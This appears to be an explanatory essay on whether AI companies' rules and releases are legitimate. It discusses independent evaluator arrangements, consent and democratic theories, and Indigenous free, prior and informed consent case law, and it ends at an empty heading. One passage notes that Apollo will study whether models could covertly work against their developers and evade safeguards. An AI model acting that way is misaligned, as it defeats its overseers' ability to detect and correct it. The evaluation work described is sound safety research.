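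Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions and that Anthropic could not veto publication.

The first results came out three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and METR was allowed to disclose the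 redactions and describe the important ones. Readers still have to take much of the argument on trust, which makes METR's independence more important.

METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgment that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. OpenAI's council on well-being had no comparable report in which to set out its objections to erotica.

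In November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

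Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." If someone not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

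Early signs are not encouraging. On December 4, 2026, EconoTimes reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

OpenAI's rules on publication are more generous than its rules on access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can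 tell readers so. This gives OpenAI some reason to be forthcoming, because repeated refusals would look bad to readers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

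Transluce does not list the power to delay a release among these terms. Anthropic likewise describes its evaluators' job as sharing "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, and says the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". An evaluator who thinks a launch should wait must persuade someone who can stop it, such as the company's leaders, its board or a government. Publishing the findings can help. NPR reported that METR's findings about Anthropic had raised concern among AI researchers and prompted calls for new regulation.

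For Transluce, however, public pressure would come too late to hold back a first release. OpenAI is giving it access to at least one model used only inside the company, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models while they remain internal. If Transluce found something alarming in one, it could warn OpenAI and the board's committee, but not the public.

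## On what grounds could a company's rules for its model be legitimate?

The members of the public and the experts whom AI companies consulted could not stop a release. Whether that makes the resulting rules less legitimate depends on where the right to make rules comes from. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, mostly with states in mind. Their answers lead to very different judgments about the consultation in which a thousand people spent a weekend advising a company on political topics but had no power to delay its March launch.

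A state tells people what to do and punishes them if they refuse, whereas an AI company's behavior document sets rules for a model and affects people only through the answers the model gives them or gives others about them. A theory of when states can legitimately give orders may therefore be too strict for a company, or may not apply to it at all.

### Consent

On the most demanding view, nobody has authority over you unless you agreed to it. Locke argued in *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690) that because people are naturally free and equal, nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent".

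Locke thought that people first agree unanimously to form a community, and the majority then binds them all, so no individual can block a decision. If people had to follow only the decisions they liked, he argued, the original agreement would be worthless. But they keep the power to dismiss a ruler who betrays their trust, because whoever appoints a deputy must be able to discard him. The thousand participants, however, did not appoint the company and can't dismiss it.

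Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, sharpened this view by separating justification from legitimacy, which people often confuse. An institution is justified if it is morally acceptable and a good thing to have. A state is legitimate if it has the exclusive right to impose duties on particular people and enforce them. He compared the state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and useful to its customers without having a right to your business. Only some dealing between you and the company could give it that right.

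Suppose the company takes the participants' advice and its chatbot becomes fairer to both political parties. By Simmons's reasoning, there is now a better case for having the chatbot, but the company has no more authority than before, even if the participants are very satisfied. Simmons rejected theories that equate legitimacy with people's belief in it, since a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. In his view, people must actually consent, and their consent must be free and informed.

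People also have to give consent individually. A thousand people can't consent on behalf of everyone else, even if the company gives them a veto. If they chose not to use it, the company would have only their agreement. Someone who wants a public veto therefore needs an argument beyond the value of consent. The standard of free, prior and informed consent in Indigenous peoples' rights avoids this problem by treating a whole people as the party that consents.

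Locke extended consent further by arguing that we give "tacit consent" to tax laws when we choose to live in a society, according to Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults*, a page accompanying a lecture on political philosophy. An AI company could say that people tacitly accept its rules when they open an account. This argument works better for a chatbot than for a country, because people choose to open an account but not where they are born. But Simmons thought that living in a state's territory was not enough, since some residents have no meaningful dealings with the state. Similarly, a candidate whom a chatbot describes to voters has had no dealings with the company.

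Under consent theory, hardly any government is legitimate, because almost nobody chose the state they live in. Lack of consent therefore can't show what is especially wrong with a company. Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to accept one whether or not they agreed to it. Simmons found gaps in that argument. Even if it works for states, it doesn't work for an AI company, because people's rights do not depend on having a chatbot.

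If legitimacy depends on consent, consulting people before a launch that has already been decided provides only information, which may help others decide whether to sign up.

### Democratic authorization

A public can also authorize rules collectively, without every member agreeing to them. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argued that a company's constitution for its model lacks the authority of a real constitution because no self-governing people stands behind it. He called the absence of such a people the "political community deficit" and compared the company's constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which looks like a court but gets its authority from Facebook.

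In 2024, this was mainly a claim about AI itself. Judges and juries can speak for a community because they belong to it and share its common sense, and Abiri argued that an AI system can't. He cited Delphi, a research system whose developers had trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments from Americans. Asked "Can I kill a tyrant?", Delphi answered that it was wrong, but it answered that it was okay when "Tyrant" was capitalized. The example is dated, since today's models can discuss tyrannicide at length. If the problem is that AI can't belong to a community, public participation can reduce it but not eliminate it, as Abiri conceded.

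Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, defined the deficit as the absence of any democratic body with authority to determine the principles that govern AI. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on what models can understand, and because new institutions could fix the problem. It also explains why Anthropic's openness about its constitution doesn't satisfy him, since publishing a document does not make the company accountable to the people the document affects.

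Abiri's remedy is a constitution that the public helps to write. After a public education campaign, people would contribute ideas through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. A smaller group would then draft the text, largely out of public view. The public would then ratify the draft, perhaps by referendum or through a vote of an elected body. "AI courts" would decide cases under the constitution, and developers would use those decisions in training. Governments could make training on the constitution a condition of deploying the most advanced models, or encourage it with fines or protection from lawsuits.

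The weekend in the example covers only the stage at which people contribute ideas. Nobody ratifies anything, so on this view the company gains some material for a constitution but no authority. Abiri would give the public a veto over the rules, but he does not ask for a public vote on each launch. In the strictest version of his plan, a model that ignored the rules could not go on sale. A company that followed them could still launch in March even if most people disliked the product.

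Control over a model's behavior can therefore be held separately from control over its release. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) rank arrangements by how much power an organization has given to a democratic process. At the lowest level with any public role, the organization receives the results of the process and interprets them as it likes. At a higher level, the results take effect unless the organization has grounds to reject them, and at a still higher level they bind it. Ovadya and colleagues note that one company could place its release decisions at one level and its behavior rules at a higher one.

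In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe the first collective decision in building an AI system as whether anyone should develop and deploy it in a given setting at all. Some uses may be wrong however well the system behaves. If people object to software that is supposed to read character from faces, letting them choose its tone of voice does not address their objection. A chatbot that discusses politics is a less clear case, because the company could meet many objections by changing how the chatbot answers.

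*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* also discusses a dispute from February 2026. The US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting, but argues that the use of AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

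Abiri is right that a company's good judgment doesn't entitle it to settle such a question. But here an elected government was demanding fewer limits. Anyone who wants democratic authorization has to say which democratic body can give it, and Abiri names legislatures, treaties and the public. He also expects different countries to write different constitutions, but companies sell the same models in dozens of countries, and he admits that smaller or poorer states might be unable to enforce theirs. In the United States, a court might also find that a duty to train models on an official text is compelled speech and strike it down.

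### Deliberation and fair procedure

Some philosophers judge a rule's legitimacy less by who authorizes it than by how people arrive at it. In a line Abiri quotes, Jürgen Habermas held that a law is legitimate only if it "could be rationally accepted by all citizens" through open discussion. Joshua Cohen argued similarly in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that legitimate decisions are those that free and equal people could agree on by giving each other reasons.

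Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied a related idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Because people disagree deeply about morality, he argued that developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs. He thought it a mistake to search for the one true moral theory and train models on it.

Consultation is worth much more on this account. A company's staff can try to imagine what a religious conservative or a blind user would find acceptable, but they will sometimes get it wrong. Asking is an obvious way to find out, as Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed with accessibility. Participants don't each need a veto, because people often accept a decision they voted against if they had a fair hearing and can respect the reasons for it.

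However, Joshua Cohen's ideal procedure is more open than most corporate consultations. Participants can put issues on the agenda, propose and criticize solutions, and have an equal voice in the decision. The company in the example has taken the launch off the agenda by settling it in advance. Suppose a participant argues that the chatbot should wait until after the next election. The company may have a good answer, such as that voters already use rival chatbots that handle politics worse. But she has no reason to accept the decision just because the company has already announced a March launch. To meet Cohen's standard, the company would have to hear her before deciding, and delay the launch if it had no good answer.

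Tegan Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that companies will do this voluntarily. They cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs mostly want quick input on narrow questions and seldom ask the public to help define the problem. Companies may also leave contentious subjects out of a consultation, deliberately or not, and steer it toward the options that least disrupt their business.

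A deeper weakness of basing legitimacy on what reasonable people could accept is that a company can always claim its rules qualify. If nobody outside the company can test that claim, the company is judging its own case.

### Contestation

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. A slave, for example, is unfree even if the master is kind. Pettit was concerned with far graver kinds of power than a chatbot company has, but the same reasoning applies. A company that consults people generously but could stop at any time leaves them dependent on its goodwill.

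Pettit's remedy includes a standing power to challenge decisions that fail to serve the public interest, for instance before a court or an ombudsman. Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for applying this to AI companies.

People need to be able to organize. Existing appeal procedures mostly handle individual complaints, such as a user's objection to the removal of a post. Lawsuits on behalf of a group often fail because nobody can prove a concrete injury or because the law gives them no grounds to sue. Cohen and Suzor cite Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an unlawful government program, as an example of many channels working in combination. Individual complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions and several official inquiries together exposed its errors. A voter who thinks a chatbot is unfair to her party has few comparable ways to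 challenge it.

Cohen and Suzor also want power divided among many partly independent bodies that check each other, inside and outside the company, with protection against dismissal for the people who do the checking. They are wary of simply giving one body a veto because, they argue, a body that can overrule another outright has no formal incentive to explain itself. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, then gave way when employees and investors demanded his return. The board had the power to remove him but never gave those groups a clear and persuasive reason.

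More blocking power does not always mean more legitimacy, because a secretive board could veto a launch as arbitrarily as a secretive company could approve one. But checks that only require an explanation also have limits. A court can make a company explain itself partly because it can order the company to act if the explanation is poor.

Finally, the public needs information that the company doesn't control. METR's published assessments of Anthropic provide some of this information, though some of the evidence is redacted. Cohen and Suzor also propose independent auditors, public incident databases, and a right to request information from companies, similar to freedom-of-information law.

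A consultation meets none of these conditions by itself, though it can help with the last. If the company publishes what the thousand people recommended, a campaign group can compare the chatbot's answers with the recommendations and complain about any differences. The group needs a channel for its complaint, but that channel doesn't have to be a veto.

Timing is a harder problem because some releases can't be reversed. A company can retrain a chatbot after a successful challenge showing that it disparages one party, but it can't take back model weights it has released. A right to complain after that kind of release is worth very little. A body that hears challenges would need the power to suspend the release while it considers them, which is a temporary veto.

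### Comparative standards

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for the whole world without a world electorate. If legitimacy required full democracy, no such body could be legitimate for the foreseeable future, but usefulness alone would be too lax a standard.

They proposed a standard in between. An institution must not persist in serious injustice. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also broadly live up to its own stated procedures and goals. Outsiders need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions, and there must be ways to hold it accountable and to revise the terms of that accountability.

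AI companies are in a similar position, since their models have users almost everywhere and no world electorate supervises them. Consultation could give their rules some legitimacy even when the launch is already decided. A company that asks a thousand people and acts on what it learns probably writes better rules than one that asks nobody, and the results of the 2023 experiment somewhat support this. The requirement to follow stated procedures also gives promises of consultation some force. A company that repeatedly announces public input and then ignores it would be less legitimate by this standard than one that never promised any.

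However, the comparison has to include other feasible arrangements, such as the same company with a regulator able to inspect its work, and not just the company's own past practice. Buchanan and Keohane also wanted global institutions to have the ongoing consent of democratic states, which partly makes up for the lack of an electorate. The WTO has member governments that can give this consent, but an AI company has at most governments that permit it to operate, and some of those have barely legislated on AI.

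Simmons would object that this shows only that an institution is justified. Being better than the alternatives does not give a company authority over anyone, just as being the best insurer in town does not make you its customer. Buchanan and Keohane can reply that they use "legitimacy" in a weaker sense, in which an institution is legitimate when people have reason to support it, or at least not to obstruct it. That sense may be more useful for judging a company that can't punish anyone.

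### Can people just leave?

All five accounts assume that the company owes the public some justification, which many people would deny. A restaurant does not need a public mandate for its menu, because anyone who dislikes the food can eat elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman called this response "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining. If users can exit, the company arguably needs no more permission than the restaurant does.

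Consent theory supports this more than one might expect. In Simmons's example of a business, the business has no right to your custom, but it doesn't need your permission to serve other people, and he says its relationship with willing customers can be "morally exemplary". Locke likewise thought that any number of people may form a community, because doing so leaves everyone else as free as before. Consent in their sense protects people from being forced into an arrangement, but it gives them no power over arrangements among others unless those arrangements harm them.

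In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues against calls for public participation in AI governance. He thinks these calls rest on weak grounds because much of AI does not involve the kind of power that requires democratic legitimation. He also considers participation redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already govern companies. And he argues that it can create injustices of its own, because it takes time and energy that some people have much less of than others. He would rather make existing public agencies more democratic than hold more consultations about AI.

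For rules that affect only the user, the exit argument is strong. If a chatbot's answers are too cautious or too chatty, the user can change the settings or try a competitor. Consultation about such rules is useful market research and needs no further justification. Through it, the company can learn what users think is wrong, which it can't learn from a canceled subscription.

But a candidate can't escape what a chatbot tells voters by closing her own account. Hirschman saw this problem in public schools, since parents who move their child to a private school still live in a community where the public schools educate everyone else. Similarly, someone who has never used a chatbot still lives among people who get their political information from one. Abiri adds that some AI systems exercise power over people by shaping what they can know and what options they have, whether or not they chose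 the system.

Leaving can also be hard for users. An employee may have to use whatever her employer has bought, and a long-standing user may lose years of saved conversations. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is an extreme example. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran even after a government-wide ban, because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. If the Pentagon can't leave quickly, a hospital or a school district may struggle to as well.

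Himmelreich would answer that regulation should protect non-users, since protecting third parties from private businesses is an ordinary job for government. That is a good answer where the government has done this job, but elsewhere nobody has authorized the company to decide how its product treats people who never agreed to use it, and the availability of competitors doesn't help them.

The accounts therefore disagree less about consultation itself than about which power has to accompany it:

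| Source of legitimacy | Is a veto necessary? | What consultation adds if release is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, but each person's veto covers only their own subjection to the rules | Information for people deciding whether to sign up |
| Democratic authorization | Yes, over the rules; control of release can be limited to models that break them | Ideas for a text that the public has yet to ratify |
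| Deliberation and fair procedure | No, but release must be open to argument and participants need a real say | Better reasons for the behavior rules, none for the release |
| Contestation | No, but an independent body must be able to demand answers or corrections, and suspend irreversible releases | A published record that challengers can use |
| Comparative standards | No, but the company must be accountable and no feasible alternative may be much better | Some evidence that the rules are better than the company would write alone |
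| Freedom to leave | No, and no lesser public power either, provided that leaving is easy and non-users are unharmed | Market research |

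## Does consent require the power to refuse? Lessons from Indigenous peoples' rights

Indigenous peoples have argued for decades with governments and mining companies over whether someone who asks for consent may go ahead without it. The standard in Indigenous peoples' rights is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which means agreement that is uncoerced, sought beforehand and based on full information. Unlike consent in Locke's and Simmons's theories, it comes from a whole people. Courts in several countries have ruled on what happens when the people say no and the government still wants the mine.

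### What each word requires

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2018), which advises the Human Rights Council, went through the standard word by word in *Free, prior and informed consent*.

"Free" means that the people face no intimidation or manipulation and have control of the process. They choose their representatives, help decide how the consultation will run, and may withdraw from it. "Prior" means before any decision that lets the proposal proceed. Talks should begin while the project is still being designed and leave the people time to decide in their own way. "Informed" means that they receive accurate information in a language they understand, including how large the project is, whether it is reversible, and what harm it could do. They should also have enough money and expertise to understand this information.

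Consent is an explicit agreement, usually written and signed. The study quotes James Anaya, a legal scholar and former UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, who insisted that consent is not simply a "yes" to a predetermined decision. Indigenous peoples must also be able to consent to each phase of a project and review their agreement as it goes on. They may refuse because the project is bad for them, or refuse for now because the process was bad.

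Indigenous peoples give or withhold free, prior and informed consent collectively, not as individuals. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples treats this consent as a safeguard for collective rights and warns that letting individuals exercise it would defeat its purpose. For example, a mining company would not obtain consent by collecting signatures from 600 villagers while bypassing their council.

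### Consent as a condition and consent as an aim

The older of the two most important international texts is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a 1989 treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it. Governments must consult Indigenous and tribal peoples in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The treaty requires consent for relocation, but if a government cannot get it, it may still move people after following legal procedures, such as a public inquiry.

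The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples followed in 2007. It is not binding, though some countries have passed laws to put it into effect. Article 10 prohibits relocating Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent, and Article 29(2) sets the same condition for storing or disposing of hazardous materials on their land. Articles 19 and 32(2), which cover laws and development projects, instead require states to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent.

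Suppose a government wants a copper mine on a people's land, negotiates in good faith for a year, and is refused. Under the wording of Article 32(2), it can argue that it has done its duty because it tried to obtain consent. If it wanted to bury toxic waste there instead, it would need the people's consent, however long it had negotiated.

Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand voted against the Declaration in 2007. Canada objected in particular that the consent requirement might work as a veto. All four countries later endorsed the Declaration.

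The Expert Mechanism interprets the two formulas as closer in meaning than they look. It describes a sliding scale on which a people's rights grow with the impact on them. If a mine is likely to have a significant, direct effect on their lives or territory, the state needs their consent even under Article 32. Colombia's Constitutional Court similarly made consent mandatory for displacement, toxic waste and anything that puts a group's existence at risk. On these readings, "in order to obtain" lets the government proceed after a refusal only when the harm is fairly modest.

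### Saramaka and Haida

The Saramaka are a people in Suriname descended from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forest. The government let companies log and mine their territory without consulting them. It argued that it was unclear who owned the land under Saramaka custom, and that Surinamese law gave the Saramaka a privilege to use the land but no property right.

In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found the Saramaka's ownership of their land clear, since the clans hold the land and allot it to families. The court protected this communal property even though Suriname had never ratified ILO Convention 169. The state therefore had to consult the Saramaka about projects on their territory. For large projects with a major impact, it also had to obtain their free, prior and informed consent.

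The judges protected the land because the Saramaka's culture and physical survival depend on it, and that reason matters for any comparison with AI. A large mine requires the Saramaka's consent because of what it would do to their relationship with the land, while a small project might require only consultation.

The court ordered Suriname to write this right into its law, and *Development versus human rights* (2018) explains that this might have meant amending the constitution. *Suriname court approves injunction filed on behalf of twelve indigenous and maroon groups*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, covers a later case in which a court in Suriname halted farming projects on about 535,000 hectares of rainforest because the government had no right to grant land without consent. The same report describes free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as a process in which developers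 meet residents and explain how a project would affect them. Developers could do this without getting the residents' agreement. The word "consent" is often used in this weaker sense, even in reports of cases that Indigenous groups win.

Canada also has a sliding scale, set out in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004). The Haida claimed a group of islands but had not yet proved their title in court. The province approved the transfer of a logging licence there to a timber company, although the Haida objected. The old forest might have been gone by the time they proved their claim.

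The Supreme Court of Canada held that the government must consult Indigenous peoples before it acts, and must consult more deeply when their claim is stronger or the potential harm is more serious. If the claim is weak and the harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. A strong claim and damage that could be permanent require "deep consultation", which can include a formal part in the decision and written reasons explaining how the people's concerns affected it. But the court said that consultation gives them no veto while their claim remains unproven.

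So the Canadian scale doesn't require consent until a nation proves title, and many First Nations need it before then. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court recognized a nation's title and held that others need its consent to use the land, unless the government can justify overriding a refusal. According to the Expert Mechanism's summary, the government can justify this only if it has consulted properly and is pursuing a compelling objective, the harm is necessary and proportionate, and the project doesn't substantially deprive future generations of the land.

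### The waste site at Chalk River

A dispute in Ontario has tested the Declaration's strictest wording. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories wants to build a permanent disposal site for radioactive waste at Chalk River, a research complex on the traditional territory of the Kebaowek First Nation. Radioactive waste is hazardous waste, which Article 29(2) explicitly covers. According to a summary by OKT Law, a Canadian law firm, Kebaowek argued that the regulator needed its consent before approving the site.

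The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, approved the project in January 2024. It said that it had no power to decide how the Declaration applied in Canadian law, and that it had to follow the existing law on consultation.

Kebaowek won the first ruling. In *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court ruled that the commission should have considered the Declaration, and she sent the decision back. According to Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025), a bulletin from another law firm, she thought the standard required the government to consult more deeply than before, take account of Kebaowek's own laws and knowledge, and negotiate toward a mutually accepted arrangement. But FPIC was "a right to a robust process" and did not guarantee a particular outcome.

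The Equity, a local newspaper, reported that she ordered the company and the commission's staff to keep consulting until September 30, 2026. Kebaowek had argued for consent but won better consultation instead, and the commission could presumably approve the site again if the talks failed.

That result has some justification. Chalk River has operated since the 1940s, and most of the waste is already there. A refusal would not remove it and might leave it in older storage. But Kebaowek has been unable to use the site for more than 75 years. If a government can put a hazard on a people's land without asking, and later cite that hazard as a reason to deny them the power to refuse, it benefits from not having asked.

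The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the text. "In order to obtain" consent can plausibly describe a process, but "no storage or disposal" without consent describes a condition. Blackhawk's reading gives the two phrases nearly the same meaning.

On October 16, 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal reversed this partial victory. In the unanimous decision, Justice Wyman Webb held that Canada's 2021 UNDRIP statute gives the government a framework for putting the Declaration's articles into effect, but does not put them into effect immediately (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). Where Canadian law and the Declaration conflict, Parliament must work with Indigenous peoples to resolve the difference. The commission had therefore been right to apply the ordinary law of consultation.

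In Webb's view, the commission had no duty to apply FPIC at all, so he did not need to decide whether it is a veto. The Supreme Court of Canada had found in 2024 that the statute incorporated the Declaration into Canadian law. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, asked Mach what that incorporation means if the Declaration's articles have no bearing on a decision like this one.

By mid-November Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court of Canada, according to a headline in the weekly digest of First Peoples Law (2026). The court has agreed to hear British Columbia's appeal in a similar case, *Gitxaala*, and lists Kebaowek as a participant. The law could therefore change again soon.

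The company has meanwhile lost a different case about the same site. Persaud explains in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* that a federal minister must reconsider a decision on species at risk there because the reasons given were inadequate. So far, the courts have done more to protect the area's endangered species than to enforce the Declaration's rule on consent.

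### Is FPIC a veto?

Those who say that consent must include the power to refuse argue that agreeing to something shows approval only if the person could have said no. If a mine will open either way, an Indigenous people may sign an agreement only to get some jobs and compensation out of it.

Between 1975 and 2015, First Nations signed benefit agreements for 198 mining projects in Canada. The Expert Mechanism notes that some signed agreements for projects they did not want but believed they could not stop. On paper, these agreements look the same as those that communities were glad to sign.

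Taking part in a consultation can count against a people even if they never agree. When Norway ordered Jovsset Ánte Sara, a Sami reindeer herder, to reduce his herd, the Supreme Court upheld the order. It cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support, although that participation had not led to consent. The Expert Mechanism worried that such rulings would discourage Indigenous peoples from participating. They may do better to stay away if a government can use their participation as evidence that it treated them fairly.

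Anaya, the best-known defender of the other view, wrote in a 2009 report to the Human Rights Council that the Declaration does not give Indigenous peoples a general "veto power" over decisions that may affect them. Instead, the Declaration makes consent the objective of consultation. Before the state decides, both sides should negotiate toward an arrangement they can accept. One reason to prefer this approach is that a veto and a government's power to proceed regardless both reward whoever refuses to negotiate.

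Governments like to quote Anaya on the veto, but his position restricts them more than those quotations suggest. He argued that the greater a project's impact on a people, the stronger the presumption that it should not go ahead without their consent, and that this presumption sometimes becomes a prohibition. He named relocation and toxic waste as cases where the state must obtain consent. By that account, Kebaowek's agreement was necessary. Anaya and Sergio Puig, another legal scholar, later wrote that neither a "mere commercial purpose" nor raising revenue is a valid ground for limiting these rights, which would exclude the main reason for most mines.

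The first camp objects that strict grounds for overriding a refusal offer little protection unless whoever applies them is strict. A government that wants the royalties from a mine will tend to find its own objective compelling. A presumption against going ahead is valuable if an independent court enforces it, but if the government decides when the presumption gives way, the people again have only a right to be consulted.

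The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples thinks that talk of a "veto" undermines the legitimacy of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). The word suggests an arbitrary refusal, but a people may refuse a project after studying it for years and finding it harmful. Still, changing the word doesn't settle what happens after a refusal. The Expert Mechanism says only that a state or company that proceeds anyway enters a "legal grey area" and may have to defend itself in court. It also wants the state to bear the burden of proof.

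Compulsory purchase is a helpful comparison. A homeowner can refuse to sell to any private buyer at any price, but the state can sometimes force a sale, for a railway perhaps, if it shows a public need and pays compensation. Most people would still think the homeowner's consent to an ordinary sale means something. That consent would be meaningless if a developer could declare its own shopping center a public need and force the sale.

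So consent requires that a refusal change what the asker is allowed to do, though it doesn't require an absolute veto. Any exceptions must be narrow, and someone other than the asker must decide whether they apply. A process without these features may still be good consultation, but calling it consent misleads the people who take part.

Refusal can also affect a project without a court enforcing it. The UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative, advises its member companies not to proceed when Indigenous peoples withhold consent. The International Finance Corporation, which lends to private companies in developing countries, requires documented consent before it funds some projects, so a refusal can keep a mining company from getting a loan even if the company could win in court.

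### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI company that consults the public resembles a mining company in some ways. Its product affects people who never agreed to it. It knows far more about the product than they do and can hire better lawyers. It also earns money if they say yes, which is a reason to distrust its judgment about whether the consultation was fair.

Most of FPIC's requirements concern the process of consultation, and a company could meet them without giving anyone a veto. The consultations so far fall well short of even these requirements. If "free" includes a say in how the consultation runs, OpenAI's 2025 survey fails, because the company chose both the prompts and the answers. Its participants had not read the Model Spec, so they were not well informed about it. OpenAI asked for views on its October 2026 Model Spec only after publishing it, which is too late to count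 as "prior". FPIC also treats consent as ongoing, but Anthropic never had to consult its 2023 participants again.

A company that claims that the public consented to its rules is therefore using the word loosely, whichever side is right about the veto.

But FPIC does not so easily support giving the public a right of refusal. It rests on self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself and control its land. The Expert Mechanism also grounds it in the fight against racial discrimination, because colonial governments justified taking the land by treating its owners as inferior. Chatbot users as a group have not lost a territory or a government to OpenAI. If every large group with a grievance against a company could claim FPIC, courts and companies might treat it as another form of customer feedback, which would harm Indigenous peoples the most.

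It is also unclear who would refuse on behalf of the people affected. The Saramaka have clans and captains who can speak for them under their own law. The people affected by a widely used model live in nearly every country and have no common institutions. If a survey panel opposed deployment, its answer would be useful evidence of what those people think, but the panel would have no authority to refuse for them.

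Blocking a model's general release would also reach much further than refusing a mine, because it would keep the model from everyone who wants it. When a people keep a mine off their land, the company can usually dig somewhere else, and others can still buy copper. FPIC gives a people the narrower power to control what happens to them and their territory. A closer equivalent would let a community keep a model out of its own schools or courts, which elected local bodies can often do already.

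However, the objection about scattered publics does not show that the company may decide alone. When the people affected by a decision have no institution to speak for them, that may be a reason to build one, or to use the governments they already have.

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), borrows part of this tradition without the claim to consent. IHRB wants companies to replace the term "stakeholders" with "rights-holders", meaning people whose lives AI materially affects, often without their knowledge. The change matters because a company can weigh a stakeholder's interest against its own, while a right limits what the company may do. But IHRB counts users, data workers and people exposed to broad social risks among the rights-holders, and most of them have no agreed way to refuse. Its practical proposals are therefore mostly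 about shared power. For communities near data centers, it suggests benefit agreements that the communities can enforce, but it acknowledges that these work only where a community already has some bargaining power. The 198 Canadian mines are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

### Where AI needs a people's consent

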